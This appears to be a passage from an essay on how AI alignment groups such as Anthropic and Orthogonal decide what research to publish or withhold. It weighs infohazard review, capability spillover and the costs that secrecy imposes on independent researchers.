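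Few other alignment groups have published a policy. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, calls responsible publication policies an important priority for AI labs, but a difficult one because AI findings can contribute to catastrophic risk. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said only that it expected to publish less in future. A LessWrong commenter who listed the policies they knew of thought Conjecture's was more public than Anthropic's and knew of no written policy at OpenAI. The commenter had also heard that the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's former research center at Oxford, was once developing one.

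### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, divides its research into three kinds in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). "Capabilities" research makes models more efficient or better at tasks in general. The company generally doesn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and studies what happens inside the models.

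Anthropic was also cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

A LessWrong reader took this to mean that Anthropic withheld capabilities research and published the rest, and disagreed with where it drew the line. One of the reader's examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anthropic counts RLHF as alignment research, but it also makes models more useful and valuable. The reader argued that much of what Anthropic had been reluctant to release in Claude probably came from RLHF and similar methods, so the company was already treating some alignment research as risky. This doesn't quite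 follow, because a company can withhold a model and still publish the method used to train it. But the example does show that a reviewer can tell little about the risk of a piece of research from the label "alignment".

The reader's other example is a rare documented case of capability spillover. Researchers at Stanford had just published Hyena, a network design meant to rival the transformer, which underlies today's large language models. They designed it to handle much longer texts and to need significantly less computation to train. They cited several of Anthropic's interpretability results in explaining the design, and wrote that progress in interpretability had made their work possible.

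This is roughly what Soares feared in 2018. The acknowledgment shows that capabilities researchers read alignment papers and use them in ways the authors probably did not plan. But researchers are often generous when they thank earlier work, and the Stanford group might have reached a similar design without it. The acknowledgment also does not show that Hyena brought AGI any closer.

A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the company does not consider any whole area of research safe to publish. It decides each release separately, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. The staff member did not say who carries out the review and thought it would be irresponsible to detail what Anthropic regards as safe. Outsiders could check Conjecture's decisions against its rules, but they don't know enough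 about Anthropic's procedure to do the same.

In a separate discussion, another commenter regretted suggesting that a secret policy was probably bad. The commenter now thought that companies get too little credit for publishing good policies and risk misunderstandings and hostile readings when they do. The commenter proposed that a company show its policy to an outside auditor, who would say publicly whether it was good. This would cost little and reveal almost nothing about the research. Outsiders would learn whether the rules were sensible, though not whether staff followed them.

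Case-by-case review avoids the main drawback of keeping research secret by default, which is that harmless and useful results can stay unpublished indefinitely. Anthropic could publish the test for flattery as soon as a reviewer was satisfied with it, and researchers elsewhere could start using it. But reviewing takes time. If a company's staff write 200 papers and posts a year, and two colleagues spend two hours each on every one, that comes to 800 hours, less than half of one person's working year. A large company can easily spare that time.

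Finding out whether a doubtful result is dangerous takes much more work. If one in ten of those papers needed two people to run experiments for three months, the company would need ten full-time researchers just for review. In practice it would have to decide most doubtful cases by judgment. Reviewers can probably recognize a training trick that way, but they would have had trouble predicting Hyena from a paper about the inner workings of transformers. Case-by-case review therefore works best against immediate uses of a result, but Soares worried about uses that might take five or ten years to appear. Such review also does less than MIRI's default to let researchers think freely.

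Anthropic's more recent public rules about disclosure cover risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its own models, rather than research papers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes these reports with some information redacted, such as details about its training methods and the organizations it works with, and aims to have credible, independent outsiders review them. A redacted training method could be an infohazard, a trade secret or both, so readers need an outside reviewer to tell them whether the redaction is justified.

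Outside review was still missing in one case in 2026, when Anthropic left an incident out of the public version of a risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, could have demanded an outside audit but had not done so. Anthropic did have Claude assess the redacted passage, and the assessment was that the incident was important and that the company could publish it in some form. Claude is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, but its assessment makes the redaction harder to defend. The episode shows that a company can have a formal route to outside review and still make the decision alone, though it doesn't show how Anthropic treats alignment papers.

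### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal, a European non-profit, in April 2023. It works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and reasoning that made up much of MIRI's older programme. Orthogonal promised to be significantly cautious about "exfohazards", its word for information that does harm if it gets out. It called Conjecture's policy a sensible precedent for sharing information internally, and considered unlisted posts a reasonable default for sharing work with outsiders. It also wanted to discuss research and strategy with MIRI, whose view of the risks it largely shared.

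Five months earlier, Conjecture had complained that no other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy. Orthogonal came closer than any group Conjecture had mentioned, but it only called the policy a sensible precedent, which is much weaker than adopting it. Its announcement names no coordinator, secrecy levels or outside reviewers, so a reader cannot tell who decides what to withhold.

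Orthogonal's default for outside readers is unlisted posts, which anyone with the link can read but people browsing the site will not come across. This does little more than limit casual attention, because readers can pass the link on. On Orthogonal's donation page, where the text is otherwise almost identical, Leake gives the default as "locked posts", which suggests that readers would need permission. A lock would give the group some control over who reads a dangerous result. Orthogonal may have tightened its policy between the two versions, or Leake may have been using the terms loosely.

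Leake's own position is stricter than the announcement. Leake argues that insights about AI, and tools that help people work with it, help those building dangerous systems more than those trying to prevent a catastrophe, so they should be easier for alignment researchers to get than for the public. Leake accepts that other people will eventually find them anyway, but thinks the delay is valuable because it gives alignment researchers more time. Leake criticizes OpenAI more for turning its GPT models into popular products than for building them, but is unsure whether public alarm about powerful AI does enough good to outweigh the extra interest in building it.

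Even so, Leake has publicly explained Orthogonal's central plan, QACI, in considerable detail. A trustworthy person would receive a gigabyte of random data and write a gigabyte in reply, which would be recorded. An idealized reasoner would then work out what the person would have written if the data had been a question. The person could answer by passing a new question to another imagined run, so they could in effect think for as long as they needed. They would eventually specify what an AI should value, and the AI would choose the action that scores best on average, given the reasoner's uncertainty about what the person would have specified.

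Publishing QACI fits Leake's views fairly well, because it describes a goal for a very powerful AI but gives no method of building one, and no existing computer could carry out the reasoning. In Soares's terms, it looks more like interval arithmetic than probability theory. Nobody outside Orthogonal can say what is in the group's unlisted or locked posts.

Orthogonal's public work also helped it raise money, which Soares expected secrecy to make harder for MIRI. One reader had dismissed Orthogonal as too similar to MIRI, then read its more important posts and donated $15,000. Another thought Leake's earlier posts were enough to show that the group deserved funding. But publishing theoretical work does not guarantee the outside criticism that secrecy would prevent. The second reader regretted that few people had commented on the research, and suspected that the posts were too technical for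 most readers to join in.

### The case for publishing nothing about AI

One LessWrong writer went further than any of these organizations and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. The writer argued that alignment researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, and that the answer will almost always be no because many more people work on capabilities and they have more resources. Anyone who learns of an insight that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful can use it.

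The larger number of capabilities researchers does not by itself show that publishing helps capabilities more than alignment. Suppose a paper saves each alignment researcher a week and each capabilities researcher a day. If there are twenty times as many capabilities researchers, they save more working days in total, but alignment still advances by a week and capabilities by a day. The argument works only if the paper saves each capabilities researcher more time than it saves each alignment researcher, or if a larger field is more likely to contain someone who can turn the paper into a breakthrough. The second condition is plausible, and Hyena may be an example.

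Several commenters objected. One thought that a civilization's best people cannot do their best thinking about AI under paranoid secrecy. MIRI's researchers had reported the opposite, but they could talk to their colleagues, whereas the writer advised people who had no private way to share an idea to keep it to themselves.

Another commenter thought people greatly overestimate how useful their ideas are to others. In this view, ideas that improve capabilities are hard to find, and researchers have learned to ignore most suggestions unless strong experimental evidence or a respected name supports them, so the valuable information is which ideas work. A third commenter agreed, and suggested that anyone who has found a better training trick and confirmed it experimentally should reconsider publishing it.

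If they are right, a group could be fairly relaxed about publishing speculation but strict about publishing test results. This supports Conjecture's decision to hide its use of published techniques, but counts against withholding half-formed theory, because nobody can yet tell it apart from the many theories that lead nowhere.

### What independent researchers cannot find out

Researchers outside these organizations cannot easily tell whether someone has already done their work in private. In September 2022, porby wrote in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* that neither they nor the people they had asked knew of any infrastructure for coordinating alignment work that should stay private. People shared documents with friends, which is hard to extend safely to a larger group. porby thought policies like Conjecture's dealt mainly with containing information, and wanted a system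 that would also help people work together.

The following January, another writer asked on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whether private research had already made independent safety research ineffective. The writer saw two ways this could happen. AI companies might stop publishing their newest designs, leaving outsiders to study outdated models, and their findings would not apply to the newer ones. Or a safety team might solve a problem and keep the solution private, so that others would spend months solving it again. Soares had listed the second possibility among the disadvantages of releasing results late.

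The writer gave no example of a project that private work had overtaken. This is only weak evidence that it seldom happens, because researchers would normally learn of the duplication only if the private result were later released. The writer did have some evidence about outdated models. Anthropic had found that a fairly small change to a transformer greatly changed how easily people could interpret it, so a lesson from one design may not apply to the next.

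The writer proposed a "private research space". Independent researchers would sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements, and could then read a laboratory's private work without becoming employees. The laboratory would pay mainly for legal and computer support. The writer expected few people to join, since academics need to publish, and worried that the extra risk of leaks might outweigh what the outside researchers contributed. The space would be more worthwhile if several laboratories ran it together, which might also lead them to agree on common rules for infohazards.

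One commenter on LessWrong disputed the premise for interpretability. The commenter thought researchers could still learn a great deal from toy models, which anyone can build, and expected at least some of the lessons to apply to larger systems. For example, they might learn how a network balances storing more features against interference between them. This answers much of the worry about outdated models but not the worry about duplication, because a company's own staff can study toy models too.

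The earlier proposal's author also replied that the private space was more practical than the original idea. They had previously admitted that the original did not seem to solve a problem that any researcher they contacted had. The January writer thought this was the wrong test, since duplication wastes the whole field's time even if no individual notices it. That is fair, but people who don't notice a problem are unlikely to sign a restrictive contract to solve it.

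Researchers with the right contacts can ask whether a lab's private work overlaps with their own. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, recalls worrying about overlap with Anthropic's private work and asking someone on the relevant team, who thought his group's methods were different enough from Anthropic's internal approach to be interesting. Such an answer can save months of work and reveals very little beyond the existence of an internal approach. At Conjecture, an employee on a secret project would have needed written permission from the project's members to give even that answer.

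Someone without Nanda's contacts has nobody to ask and may be unsure what they can safely discuss. Conjecture's policy had no rule for conversations between friends. One reader wanted to convince a friend that AGI was near, which meant talking about capabilities, and asked the company what rule to follow.
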